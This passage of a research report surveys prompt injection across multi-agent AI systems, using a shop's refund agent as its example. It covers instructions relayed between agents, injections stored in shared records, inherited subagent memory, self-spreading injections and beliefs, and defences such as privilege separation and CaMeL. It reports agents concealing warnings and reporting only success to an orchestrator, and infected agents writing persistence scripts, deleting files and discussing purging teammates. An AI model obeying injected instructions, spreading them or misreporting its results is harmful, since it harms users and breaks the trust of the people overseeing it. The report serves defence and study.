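Even when one agent recognizes the danger, the system may still carry out the attack. In several Crew AI runs, the coding agent recognized the program as malicious and wrote warnings into it, but it reported only success to the orchestrator and left out the warnings. The orchestrator then ordered it to run the program. In one AutoGen run, an agent refused to write harmful code, a second agent wrote it with a note advising against running it, and a third ran it.

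### The same command from a user, a document and another agent

*The Dark Side of LLMs* (Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways of delivering a harmful command to 18 models. In the first, a user typed the command to an agent that could run commands on a computer. In the second, the command was hidden in a document that such an agent looked up while answering a harmless question. In the third, one agent could look up the document and send requests to a second agent, but only the second could run commands.

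Of the 18 models, 17 ran the command when the user typed it, 15 when it came from the document, and all 18 when it came from another agent. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 3.3 and Llama 4 ran it when it came from another agent but not when it came from the document.

These counts exaggerate how reliably the attacks work. Lupinacci and colleagues tried six texts on each model, up to three times each, and counted a model as vulnerable if a single attempt succeeded. A model that ran the command in one attempt out of ten would have an 85% chance of counting as vulnerable after 18 attempts. The success rate of the most effective text for each route is more informative. It was 77.8% through a document and 100% through another agent.

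Lupinacci and colleagues attribute the difference to trust between agents, but two other things changed along with the sender. The first agent passed on the bare command without the manipulative text that surrounded it in the document, so the second agent received fewer signs of an attack. In addition, the second agent's only job was to carry out the instructions it received. To test the effect of trust alone, a researcher could give the second agent the same bare command twice, labelled once as from a user and once as from another agent.

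How a company should fix the problem depends on why the second agent complied. Better training might help if models trust other agents too much, but if the agent complied because of its job description, the company can change the description itself.

### Instructions that wait in shared records

An injected instruction can also remain in storage, such as the customer record where the shop's reader agent saves its notes. Another agent may act on it a week later while working for an employee with wider permissions. Security researchers call this second-order prompt injection.

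Aaron Costello, then head of security research at the security company AppOmni, showed how an injected instruction can get from one agent to another in Now Assist, a set of AI agents that the software company ServiceNow sells to businesses. According to AppOmni, he created a user who could file support tickets but not read other people's. As that user, he filed a ticket with an instruction planted in its description. An administrator then asked an agent that categorizes tickets to process it. That agent couldn't edit records, so Now Assist found one that could. The second agent copied text from a restricted ticket into Costello's ticket, where the low-privileged user could read it. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. In other tests, Costello got agents to give a user administrator rights and to email data out of the system.

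Two settings made this possible. By default, Now Assist agents published to the same channel join one team and can find each other, often without the administrator knowing. They also normally act with the permissions of whoever starts the task, in this case the administrator. The attacker therefore used the administrator's permissions, as Hardy's user had used the compiler's.

AppOmni says ServiceNow confirmed that the agents were working as intended and clarified its documentation. Costello didn't dispute that, and told The Hacker News (2025) that the discovery was alarming because "it isn't a bug in the AI". Customers can put agents in separate teams or require a person to approve sensitive actions. But calling the behaviour intended leaves customers to discover a risk they did not choose, and many will keep the default settings.

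AppOmni has a commercial interest in the case because in November 2025 it announced a product for monitoring Now Assist agents (AppOmni, 2025). Its article describes what Costello achieved in a test he set up himself, and does not report a success rate or an example of a criminal using the method.

An agent's long-term memory can carry injections in the same way. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) lists poisoned memory as one of four attacks that separate research teams published within about ten days in July 2026.

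### What a new subagent inherits

When an agent creates a subagent, the framework determines how much of the parent's memory the subagent receives. *When Child Inherits* (Cai, Zhang and Hei, 2026) distinguishes between subagents that receive all of it, a selected part, or none. If every new agent receives a full copy, a single injection in the main agent's context reaches every subagent it later creates, and every subagent those create, even if no agent writes the instruction into a message.

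Cai and colleagues found full copying in OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent framework. They told the main agent to read out a file whenever a user mentioned a particular word. They then had it create a subagent to tell jokes about history, without mentioning the file. When they used the word in a message to the subagent, it read out the file. The test shows that subagents inherit instructions, but it doesn't show how often an outsider could plant one, because the researchers gave the main agent the rule themselves.

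Inheritance is more dangerous when the subagent also has powerful tools. OpenClaw gives subagents every tool by default except those for managing conversations, so a subagent that only needs to tell jokes could receive both a planted instruction and the tools to carry it out. When Cai and colleagues enabled command-line access, a subagent followed their instructions to set a disguised program to start automatically at each login.

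Copying also makes an injection harder to clean up. The subagent receives a copy of the parent's memory when it is created, so removing the instruction from the parent later doesn't remove it from the subagent. If the shop found a planted sentence in its main agent's context, it would also have to find every subagent created since the sentence arrived.

Shared files create a similar timing problem. In another demonstration, the main agent read a file, found that it contained the word "safe" and recorded it as verified. Meanwhile, a subagent changed the file. The record still described it as safe, so any agent that relied on the record would have been wrong.

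Two other frameworks, Hermes and Agent Zero, start each subagent from a prompt written for its role instead of copying the whole conversation. An injection reaches the subagent only if the parent includes it in that prompt, so inheritance works more like an ordinary message. Cai and colleagues call this a partial barrier and attribute it mostly to the frameworks having fewer features, so it could disappear as developers add features.

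The researchers reproduced the OpenClaw results with models from five more companies, including GPT-5.2-Codex and DeepSeek-V3.2. This supports their view that the weakness lies mainly in the framework, so a better model alone probably wouldn't fix it. These demonstrations show that an injected instruction can spread between agents, but they don't give success rates.

### Do connected agents trust each other by default?

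In October 2026, news reports based on work by the security researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin covered trust between agents that connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for linking agents to tools and data. According to Antipov (2026), in *ИИ-агенты научились заражать друг друга командами через доверительные связи MCP*, an agent may check a request from a trusted internal component less strictly than one from outside. A French report, *Le Model Context Protocol (MCP), utilisé pour les communications entre agents IA*, makes the stronger claim that agents trust every other internal agent by default.

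MCP connects agents to tools, while other protocols, such as Google's Agent2Agent, connect agents to each other. Mohiuddin's preprint *Protocol Pivoting* (2026) argues that each protocol's security model assumes the protocol operates alone, so an attacker could enter through one protocol and exploit the trust between them to reach a capability that only another provides. The abstract describes three such scenarios but gives no measurements of how often agents accept each other's requests.

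The best-documented part of the reports concerns a different problem, server-side request forgery, which lets an outsider make a server send requests to addresses the outsider chooses. Stanciuc (2026), in *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw*, describes how several organizations fixed this flaw in their MCP servers, the programs that give agents access to tools. Antipov notes that Google rated its version 8 out of 10 for severity and has fixed it. This is a confused deputy in conventional software, and it would be dangerous even with only one agent connected. The repairs confirm that the servers had a serious bug, but they are poor evidence that agents trust each other by default. The experiments by Lupinacci and colleagues and the Now Assist case are better evidence, although each concerns particular systems and settings.

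Trust can also affect which agent gets the work. In *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems*, Qiao, Cabilangan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o and a Gemini Pro model choose an agent to book flights from the agents' self-descriptions. When two descriptions differed mainly in how positive they sounded, the models chose the more positive one about 98% of the time. An orchestrator that selects agents this way relies on what the agents' owners claim about them.

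### When a handoff works against the attacker

A handoff also gives the attack another chance to fail. Let *a* be the chance that a single agent with all the tools acts on an injection it reads. In a two-agent version, let *r* be the chance that the first agent's report carries the instruction in a usable form, and *q* the chance that the second agent then acts on it. The handoff helps the attacker only if

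*rq* > *a*.

Suppose a single agent would obey 5% of injected instructions. In a chain of two, if the first agent passes on 30% of injections and the second obeys half of those, the attack succeeds 15% of the time, three times as often as against the single agent. If the first agent passes on only 5%, the attack succeeds 2.5% of the time. In a chain of three, such as the shop's, the success rate is also multiplied by the fraction of injections that the middle agent passes on.

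Summaries probably drop many injected instructions because they don't seem relevant, as happened to many of the false numbers in Singh and Pawar's chain. Nobody had chosen those numbers to survive a summary, but an attacker can choose an instruction that looks like part of the job. For example, a careful reader would keep a refund account in a summary.

Lupinacci and colleagues found a case where the handoff stopped the attack. They replaced the command line with a tool that only tests the connection to a network address, and attached the harmful command to the address. Three models, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, ran the command when it came from a user or a document. None of them did in the two-agent version, because the second agent picked out the address it needed and ignored the rest. With a more flexible tool, whose options could start other programs, the attack worked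 on all three again.

The second agent could discard the injection because the tool had no obvious place for it. The shop's refund tool, however, needs an account number, and the attacker supplies one.

Qiao and colleagues also tested a group chat in which a secret did not spread between agents. They told the secret to one of three agents running Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024. Attempts to extract it mostly failed, and in the one case where the agent revealed it, the other two didn't repeat it. In a second system, a main agent passed requests to an agent that held a secret key. A single request for the key failed in all five trials, but repeating the request up to 15 times succeeded in three of five. These results are only suggestive because there were so few trials, and the attacks came directly from the user, but an attacker who injects instructions by email can usually make repeated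 attempts too.

It is hard to know how far these rates apply to the models of late 2026. Triedman and colleagues used models from 2024, and Lupinacci and colleagues tested models available by July 2025. Newer models seem to resist injections better when they read them directly, as GPT-5 did in Hofer and colleagues' tests. That lowers *a*, but may lower *r* and *q* much less if the second agent sees only a polite request from the first agent.

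A more capable model can also make an attack that takes several steps more likely to succeed. When Triedman and colleagues tried to steal data through Crew AI, the attack succeeded in 18 to 65% of runs with GPT-4o as the orchestrator and in 3 to 42% with the weaker GPT-4o-mini. None of these studies tested the same injection on one of today's leading models both directly and through a handoff, which is the comparison the shop would need.

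## Can an injected instruction keep spreading by itself?

The planted sentence in the shop's email redirects one refund and spreads no further. An instruction is self-spreading if an agent that follows it also passes it on, so that the next agent can do the same. In the shop, a self-spreading instruction would make the actor redirect the refund and also copy the instruction into a customer record or an outgoing email, where another agent might read it.

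Such an instruction doesn't have to succeed every time. If an agent passes it to a fraction *p* of the agents it meets, and meets *m* of them before somebody removes the instruction, it affects *pm* new agents on average. The number of affected agents grows when

*pm* > 1,

so an instruction that gets through in one meeting out of five needs each agent to meet more than five others. The shop's chain ends at the actor, so copying gains an attacker little there. It matters once the shop's agents write to records or mailboxes that many other agents read.

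Two demonstrations from 2024, Morris II and Prompt Infection, made injected instructions copy themselves, using models that developers have since replaced. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) classifies both as attacks through shared memory. The memory stored incoming text word for word and supplied it to agents later, so the attacker didn't have to persuade any agent to pass the text on.

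Experiments in an August 2026 project by the Anthropic Fellows Program and Anthropic tested whether agents will spread an idea through ordinary conversation. In this project, a "mind virus" is an idea or goal that leads the agents who adopt it to pass it on to others.

### A programming team with one infected member

In the first experiment, six agents worked on a shared programming project. They took tasks from a common queue, shared files and sent each other private messages. The researchers put a belief, and the aim of spreading it, into the standing instructions of one agent, whose only tool was messaging. They had used an automated search to find wordings that spread well. Two of the beliefs were fairly harmless (concern for whales and for the welfare of AI systems), and two were harmful (the dominance of one country, and of AI over humans).

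The researchers used each agent's private memory file to decide whether it had adopted a belief. At the end of a run, every agent learns that its context is about to disappear and gets one last turn to write down what is important to it. Another model then scores the file from 0 to 3. Only a 3, which means the file clearly advocates the belief, counts as an infection. Judging the conversations or questioning the agents afterwards gave noisier results. The file is still an imperfect measure. DeepSeek V3.2 scored low on AI welfare because it didn't write to its memory, apparently because it lacked the skill. An agent can also advocate a belief in its file without ever sending it to anyone.

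Infected agents changed what they worked on. In one run, a team of Claude Haiku 4.5 agents began writing software to interpret whale calls. In runs with Gemini 3 Flash and the AI supremacy belief, agents often wrote scripts to keep the message in place, and some discussed "purging" teammates who had not joined, even when both agents in the conversation had started uninfected. More serious actions were rare. In 1 of 20 runs, agents sent a network command to the cloud service that hosted them.

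The belief spread much less when the first agent could message only one other agent, which could reach the remaining four, than when it could message all five directly. This was because the belief usually failed to spread beyond the intermediate agent, although it got through in some runs.

The second version is the better test of self-spreading because, when the first agent can reach everyone, it does much of the persuading itself. A high infection rate may then only mean that one persistent agent can persuade five others.

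### A chain of agents that forget

The second experiment removes the constant contact. Two agents meet and take ten turns each, and then the software wipes their contexts and keeps only their files. One of these files, copied from OpenClaw's design, describes the agent's character and goals. The agent can rewrite it, and the software inserts it into the agent's standing instructions at the start of each session. Agents whose files now contain the idea, along with directions likely to make them spread it, then meet clean agents, and the process repeats for up to ten hops.

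The beliefs from the programming team did poorly here. Some kept spreading but lost their meaning as agents retold them. One message started out about the dominance of American technology and ended as a remark about the type of computer the agents ran on. The infection rate did not fall as the meaning faded, so counting infected agents would not have shown that the original idea was gone. A new search that scored candidates over two hops found versions that kept most of their meaning, mainly by getting agents to copy them exactly.

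The researchers also tested four instructions to perform an action: leaving a file advertising a cryptocurrency, secretly changing how a programming tool marked files, deleting files from a user's home directory, and running an installation script from an unknown source. All four spread with both main test models, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. The table shows what happened when an infected agent interacted with a clean one.

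| Where the infected agent had the instruction | Spread | Failed because of the sender | Failed because of the receiver |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent, planted by the researchers | 61% | 1% | 38% |
| Later agent, in the character file | 55% | 23% | 22% |
| Later agent, only in other files | 17% | 68% | 14% |

Among the later agents, 88% had the instruction in the character file, which gives an average success rate of about 50%. At that rate, the infection grows if each agent meets more than two others. If each agent meets three others, one infected agent would lead to about 58 new infections at the tenth hop. With only one meeting each, fewer than one chain in a thousand would get that far. At a 17% success rate, each agent would need to meet at least six others for the infection to grow.

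Where an agent stores the instruction therefore seems to matter a great deal. Text in the character file enters the next session as part of the agent's standing instructions, whereas the agent often overlooks or dismisses text in an ordinary file. But the agents chose where to store the text, and those that chose an ordinary file may have been less convinced to begin with, which could explain some of the gap.

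The same explanation would fit the bottleneck in the programming team, where only the first agent had the belief in its standing instructions. But the team's beliefs came from a search that rewarded spread in the fully connected network, while the chain's came from a search that rewarded spread over two hops. Either difference could explain why the second hop was easier in the chain.

### Differences between models

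Harmful beliefs spread less well than benign ones, and the more capable models were often harder to infect, with some exceptions. The same model could also resist one kind of content and spread another:

| Model | AI supremacy in the programming team | Action instructions in the chain |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Did not spread | Did not spread |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Did not spread | Spread |
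| GPT-5.4 | Did not spread | Spread about as well as with Claude Haiku 4.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Spread | Spread |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused the instruction even as the first agent in the chain. It deleted the instruction from its own character file and warned the agent it met. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also very resistant, but less so when its character file was blank.

Claude Haiku 4.5 never spread a harmful ideology in either experiment, but it did spread an instruction to delete a user's files that described the deletion as routine cleaning of a shared machine. Models seem to resist openly harmful content better than harmful content that looks harmless. Similarly, GPT-4o refused open requests for malicious code but ran it when a web page disguised its purpose. Some agents noticed the danger in the installation script because they read it before running it.

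The comparison favours models that the search did not target. The researchers tuned their texts to Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, whereas an attacker targeting GPT-5.4 would tune to that model. They did try a search against Claude Sonnet 4.6, using harmless actions, but it failed.

### A one-paragraph warning

Papadopoulos and colleagues almost completely stopped the spread by adding a short paragraph to the clean agents' character files that warned them about self-spreading patterns of thought. The warning still worked when the researchers searched again for texts that would overcome it. Warned agents often persuaded the infected agent to delete the instruction from its file.

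Other conditions had smaller effects. Agents with a blank character file were easier to infect. Giving agents tasks reduced the spread, mostly because infected agents kept doing leftover work instead of passing the instruction on. Agents were also more suspicious when they believed they had met through a social network.

The warning describes the attack that follows it almost exactly, so it may work less well against an instruction that spreads without looking like an idea or a protocol. A company would also want to know how often a warned agent refuses legitimate requests, because in Xie and colleagues' comparison, two guards that stopped most false claims also left few usable results.

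Filtering by vocabulary would probably be a weaker defence. Many of the evolved texts used language about consciousness, resonance and science fiction, but mostly because the model that wrote them tends to use it. Fresh drafts contained these themes about as often as texts that had survived the search. Harmful texts without the themes spread less well on average, but a search that avoided the themes still found texts that spread well.

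### Copying that needs no persuasion

On September 25, 2026, OpenAI published examples of injections that its own models copied into their output. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) describes how GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated system for finding weaknesses, looked for text that would make an agent carry out an attacker's task and repeat the injection where others could read it. GPT-Red found the first such text in June, while OpenAI was preparing GPT-5.6.

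The tests covered email, file systems, code comments and the workplace chat service Slack. According to CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026), the attacking and vulnerable models were both based on GPT-5.4-mini in the email and file tests, and both were GPT-5.5 in the Slack test.

In the simplest example, a user asks an agent to answer an email about a training session. An injection in the email leads the agent to include the whole email in its reply, which carries the injection to the recipient. In another example, a false system warning leads an agent to delete a folder of reports and then copy the attack into a file. The Slack attack draws the agent away from its task through a series of messages that each look relevant.

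In the email example, the agent only has to copy text, not adopt a belief or join a cause. People often quote emails in their replies, so a model is unlikely to treat the request as unusual. Exact copying also avoids the gradual loss of meaning that weakened the ideologies as they passed along the chain.

However, as Cross points out, OpenAI's examples show only one agent reproducing the injection. Nobody had a second agent read the reply and copy the text again, so the examples don't give a value for *p*. The programming team's results suggest that a second hop can be much harder than the first. All the tool calls were simulated, and OpenAI reported no sign of such an attack in a real incident. It now includes self-copying injections in training and expects later models to resist them better.

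### One stubborn agent in a network

An attacker who controls one agent may be able to sway the others without any injected instruction. Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026) model how this happens in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*. In a press release about the paper, idw's *When Stubbornness Becomes a Security Problem* (2026), Abedini gives the example of agents from several companies working together, where one company sets up its agent to steer the group's decision in its favour.

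The model comes from sociology, where Friedkin and Johnsen developed it to describe how people's opinions change in a group. Let *b*ᵢ(*t*) be the probability that agent *i* assigns to an answer in round *t*. Then

*b*ᵢ(*t*+1) = *γ*ᵢ*s*ᵢ + (1 − *γ*ᵢ) [*α*ᵢ*b*ᵢ(*t*) + (1 − *α*ᵢ) ∑ⱼ *w*ᵢⱼ*b*ⱼ(*t*)].

Here *s*ᵢ is agent *i*'s original belief, and *γ*ᵢ is its stubbornness, or how strongly that belief pulls it back. *α*ᵢ is the weight it gives to its own current opinion rather than its neighbours', and *w*ᵢⱼ is the share of its attention to neighbours that goes to agent *j*.

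Suppose one attacker never changes its answer, and all the other agents are identical and begin by giving that answer no chance. If each of them gives the attacker a share *w* of its attention, they all settle at

*b* = *λw* / (*γ* + *λw*), where *λ* = (1 − *γ*)(1 − *α*).

The table applies this formula to a group in which everyone talks to everyone, with *α* = 0.5. The inputs are illustrative.

| Group | Final belief in the attacker's answer |
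|---|---|
| 5 ordinary agents, stubbornness 0.1 | 47% |
| 20 ordinary agents, stubbornness 0.1 | 18% |
| 5 ordinary agents, stubbornness 0.3 | 19% |
| 5 ordinary agents, stubbornness 0.1, half the attention to the attacker | 31% |
| Any number of ordinary agents, no stubbornness | 100% |

Rows two to four correspond to the three protections that Abedini and colleagues derive, which are adding honest agents, making agents more stubborn, and reducing trust in a likely attacker. The last row shows that adding honest agents only delays the attacker's success if those agents have no lasting attachment to their original beliefs. Stubborn agents are also slower to correct their first answers and may never agree.

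The attacker in this model only argues. It can't rewrite another agent's instructions, and the other agents aren't instructed to pass its view on. They repeat the view because they have adopted it. This differs from prompt injection, but it resembles the case of the fully connected programming team, where one persistent agent could reach all the others.

Abedini and colleagues report that the equation closely matched the behaviour of several model families, in fully connected networks and in networks with a central hub. *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) found a less consistent fit. If each agent's lasting belief is the same as its first opinion, the equation implies that the group can never move outside the range of those first opinions. Some model families stayed within that range, but in others the probability given to the correct answer moved outside it. A builder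 who estimates agents' lasting beliefs from their first answers could therefore misjudge where the group will end up.

### From simulations to deployed systems

Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that mind viruses are a "real but currently limited risk". The agents in their experimental chain started with little to do, had ten turns to talk and could rewrite part of their own standing instructions, all of which probably helped the infection. But the agents also had few tools and little time, and the researchers did not try to make their search as strong as possible, which may have lowered the infection rate. The 50% success rate is therefore a poor forecast for any real network. The comparison between warned and unwarned agents is more likely to hold in real networks, since both groups worked under the same artificial conditions.

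Injected instructions spread less in the more realistic tests. The researchers built a local copy of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that had tens of thousands of members at its peak. Their usual search found no text that spread there, because agents trusted posts less than direct messages, and unrelated posts diluted the content. They had moderate success with Gemini 3 Flash only after adding a conventional malicious script that overwrote the character file. In records of the real Moltbook, they found several attempts at self-spreading messages but no evidence that any had been very successful.

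A course of action can spread between agents without an attacker. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026), the evaluator METR found that agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation had spread one among themselves through messages, with no outsider directing them.

The researchers consider the risk limited partly because attackers seldom need self-spreading text today. The agents in a typical team share a computer, so an attacker who controls one already has access to the machine. On an open social network, flooding the site with posts may be easier than getting agents to repeat one.

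This could change as companies give each agent only the access its job requires. An attacker might then have to get through several agents to reach the one that can pay refunds, and an instruction that copies itself could do that. Privilege separation limits what each infected agent can do, but gives attackers a reason to infect more of them. Cleanup would also be harder, because a company would have to reset nearly all the infected agents at once, or those it missed could reinfect the others.

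## What limits the harm an injected instruction can do?

The shop can make its agents less likely to obey an injected instruction, and it can limit the damage when one does. If an injection works with probability *p* and can cost at most *L*, the average loss per attempt is at most *pL*. If the refund agent obeys 3% of injections and its tool pays out up to $5,000, the average loss could reach $150 per attempt. If ordinary code caps each refund at the order total of $140, the average loss at 3% is at most $4.20, and it can't exceed $140 even if the agent obeys every injection.

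Better training lowers *p*, while changes to the surrounding system mostly lower *L*. A cap enforced in ordinary code holds no matter how persuasive the injected text is.

### Training a model to resist

OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes how the company trains its models against an automated attacker of the same name. OpenAI trained GPT-Red and a group of defending models together on simulated tasks in which GPT-Red controls one piece of content, such as an email or a tool's output. The training rewards GPT-Red for causing a real failure and the defenders for resisting the attack while still completing their task, so a defender can't earn the reward by refusing everything. By the end of training, GPT-Red could successfully attack nearly every model it faced, up to and including GPT-5.5, and OpenAI used its attacks to train GPT-5.6.

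On OpenAI's hardest benchmark for direct injections, GPT-5.6 Sol failed one sixth as often as the company's best production model from four months earlier. It failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, and OpenAI found no loss of ordinary capabilities.

The 0.05% figure measures resistance to the attacker that supplied the training examples, so it may overstate resistance to a new one. It also covers direct injections, whereas the shop's concern is indirect ones. OpenAI reports accuracy above 97% on several indirect-injection benchmarks. An older kind of attack imitates the model's own reasoning, and its success rate against GPT-5.1 reached 95% or more. OpenAI now says this attack still succeeds, but in fewer than 10% of attempts.

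In an OpenAI test that resembles the shop, GPT-Red practised on a simulated copy of an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office, then attacked the live agent. The machine had a minimum price, but it was only $0.50. GPT-Red got the agent to cut an expensive item to that price, to order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for the same price, and to cancel another customer's order.

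Later models still fail on some indirect injections. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports OpenAI's October scores for GPT-6 Sol, which were 99.99% for direct injections and 97.13% for indirect ones. The second figure means about one failure in 35. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the model did about as well as Claude Opus 5 or better on every reported injection test, but it is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions.

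An attacker can also keep trying. At a 3% success rate, 50 independent attempts have a 78% chance of producing at least one success, and emails cost almost nothing to send. In Hofer and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 gave way within four attempts in 30% of cases. (Four attempts at their 5% average rate could succeed in at most 20% of cases, so the two figures probably average over different attacks.)

Other ways of lowering *p* have the same weakness. The written warning nearly stopped self-spreading text in Papadopoulos and colleagues' experiments, but it gives no guarantee. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) points out that filters that looked strong on fixed tests did much worse against attackers who adapted to them.

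### Six ways to restrict an agent

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, assume that some injections will always fool a model. They argue that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger a harmful action. They describe six designs, and the table shows how they apply to the shop.

| Pattern | How it could work in the shop | What an injected email could still do |
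|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Trigger the wrong action on the list |
| Plan, then execute | The agent fixes its list of tool calls before opening the email | Change the amount or the account in a planned call |
| Map-reduce | A separate model call reads each email and returns only yes or no | Get a wrong answer for that one email |
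| Dual model | A model with no tools reads the email, and a model with tools uses the result without seeing it | Corrupt the result |
| Code, then execute | As above, but the model with tools writes a complete program first | Corrupt a value the program uses |
| Context minimization | The software deletes the email from the context once it has served its purpose | Influence the step that reads it |

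None of the six patterns fully protects the shop, because a refund agent must take some information from the email. Each also makes the agent less flexible. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of a database agent that can't read the results of its own queries and so can't judge whether it has enough data to answer. An action selector can't carry out reasonable requests its designers didn't foresee.

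### Taking the dangerous tool away from the reader

Privilege separation means giving each agent only the data and tools its part of the task needs. The idea comes from operating systems, where it keeps an attacker who takes over one process from controlling the whole machine.

Cheng and Tsao (2026) tested privilege separation on an email assistant in *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw*. They started with 22,899 attack emails from a public competition, of which 649 succeeded against a single agent running GPT-5-mini. They then divided the work between a reader agent, whose only tool stored a summary, and an actor agent, which could send email but saw only the summary. In some tests, the summary was a structured record with fields for the sender, the subject, a short description and any requested actions.

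| Design | Successful attacks, of 649 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with a structured summary | 92 | 14.18% |
| Two agents with a free-text summary | 2 | 0.31% |
| Two agents with a structured summary | 0 | 0% |

Dividing the tools mattered much more than the format. The improvement is somewhat exaggerated, because Cheng and Tsao selected attacks that had worked once, and some would probably have failed on a second run against the original agent too. They also didn't test attacks designed to survive the summary.

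The reader let most of the injections through. A simple checker, which recorded problems without blocking anything, found injected content in 63.7% of the structured summaries. The actor ignored it, probably because its task was to summarize emails and writing to a stranger was not part of that. Injected instructions are harder for the shop's actor to ignore, since it is supposed to do what the summary requests. The second agents in Triedman and colleagues' experiments also had to act on what they received, and they often carried out the attack.

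### A form instead of a summary

Jacob and colleagues restrict the handoff further. Their reader can't act, and it can't send free text to the agent that can. It fills in a form whose fields accept only whole numbers, decimal numbers, yes or no, or a choice from a fixed list, and software rejects everything else. The software also limits how many values the reader can send, since a long enough list of numbers could spell out a message.

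The shop's form could have one field for the type of request (refund, replacement, question or other) and another for the number of broken lamps (0, 1 or 2). Ordinary code would look up the order in the sender's customer account, multiply the number of broken lamps by $70 and pay the account on file.

The planted sentence from the earlier example can no longer reach the actor, because the form has no field for a bank account. A self-copying instruction would stop at the same point. The form also prevents a misread amount, because the reader no longer outputs one.

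An injection can still make the reader enter 2 when only one lamp broke. The actor would then refund $140, and nothing in the form would look wrong. Jacob and colleagues say that their method doesn't prevent this kind of deception. The damage is smaller, though, because the money goes to the customer on file and can't exceed the price of the order. The injection also gives an attacker little advantage over a dishonest customer, who could get the same refund by claiming that both lamps broke.

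The drawback of this protection is that if a customer's old account has closed and she really needs the refund sent elsewhere, the reader would have to choose "other" and leave the case to an employee. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people approve unsafe actions, so the shop would want few such cases.

Some information can bypass the actor. In Jacob and colleagues' calendar assistant, the reader stores a meeting's description under a name, and the software copies it into the calendar without showing it to the agent that chooses the time. This protects that agent, but another agent could later read the description in the calendar. Similarly, if the shop's reader saved free-text notes to customer records, the form would not stop another agent from later reading injected instructions in those notes.

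### A plan the email cannot change

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, fixes the plan before any model reads untrusted text and then tracks where each piece of data came from. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe how it works. In the shop, it would handle the lamp email like this:

1. A planning model reads the shop's request and the descriptions of the tools, but not the email. It writes a short program that reads the email, finds out what broke, looks up the order and pays the refund.
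2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program.
3. When the program needs a fact from the email, a second model with no tools extracts it. The interpreter stores the answer without showing it to the planning model.
4. The interpreter labels each value with its source and with who may see it. Anything calculated from that value inherits the labels.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against the shop's rules. One rule might be that a refund account must come from the shop's own records.

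The first three steps prevent the email from adding an action to the plan, but not from supplying a false account number to an action already there, which is why the labels and rules matter. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) describes a similar limit of sandboxes, which restrict a program's access to the rest of the computer. If a sandbox allows email at all, an injection can still send out private data in a plausible message.

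Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, reran CaMeL with and without the rules. Without the rules, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded against an agent using MiMo-v2.5. With them, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed far fewer tasks.

Two other attacks succeeded without the rules because the planning model, told to follow the instructions in a file precisely, wrote a program that could call any tool the file named. The plan was fixed, but it allowed every possible action. A plan therefore protects only to the extent that it is specific. The original CaMeL evaluation also included a payment whose details came from a document, and Debenedetti and colleagues placed that case outside the attacks CaMeL is meant to stop. The shop's situation is similar because its assistant is meant to act on strangers' requests, so the shop has to decide in advance which requests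 a customer may make.

CaMeL's rules apply to single tool calls, and *CaMeLoT* (2026) adds rules that apply to a whole run. The shop could use them to require that no order receives two refunds, or that every rejected request eventually reaches an employee.

### What the protection costs

In *Twin Agent*, Hu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) look for a compromise between a fixed form and free text. One agent reads the untrusted material, and the other takes the actions. At each step, the reading agent may send the acting agent a hint of at most 100 characters (200 in one test) about what to do next. A detector checks each hint for injections.

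The table compares this design with the typed form and CaMeL. Each cell gives the rate without protection, then the rate with it. The tests differ, so the fairest comparisons are within a row.

| Design | Test and model | Tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed form | Shopping, GPT-4o | 21.8% → 22.4% | 31.7% → 0% |
| Typed form | Scheduling, GPT-4o | 90.0% → 91.0% | 63.0% → 0% |
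| Typed form | Bug fixing, GPT-5.2 | 68.3% → 45.0% | 98.9% → 0% |
| Short hints | Bug fixing, GPT-5.2 | 61.2% → 62.5% | 97.0% → 0% |
| No message at all | Bug fixing, GPT-5.2 | 61.2% → 0% | 97.0% → 0% |
| Short hints | AgentDojo, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61.9% → 62.9% | 41.5% → 0.1% |
| CaMeL | AgentDojo, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61.9% → 30.9% | 41.5% → 0% |

AgentDojo is a set of office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. Hu and colleagues gave CaMeL three attempts at each program instead of its usual ten, which they say lowered its score from about 35%.

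The typed form did not reduce performance where the reader could express what mattered in a few numbers or choices, such as free time slots for scheduling. It reduced performance by 23 percentage points in bug fixing, where the details of a written report matter. The shop's refunds look more like scheduling than bug fixing, although an email about a lamp that "isn't right either" would be hard to fit into the form.

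The hints preserve more information, but they are free text and give no guarantee. Hu and colleagues also tried an attack designed for their system, and they could always get the reading agent to forward a prepared hint. These hints got past the detector at least once in 57 of 232 tasks, and the acting agent carried out the attack in 11 of the 232 (4.7%). When they ran those 11 tasks five more times each, no attack succeeded, so the successes depended partly on luck. The design also cost about twice as much to run as a single agent.

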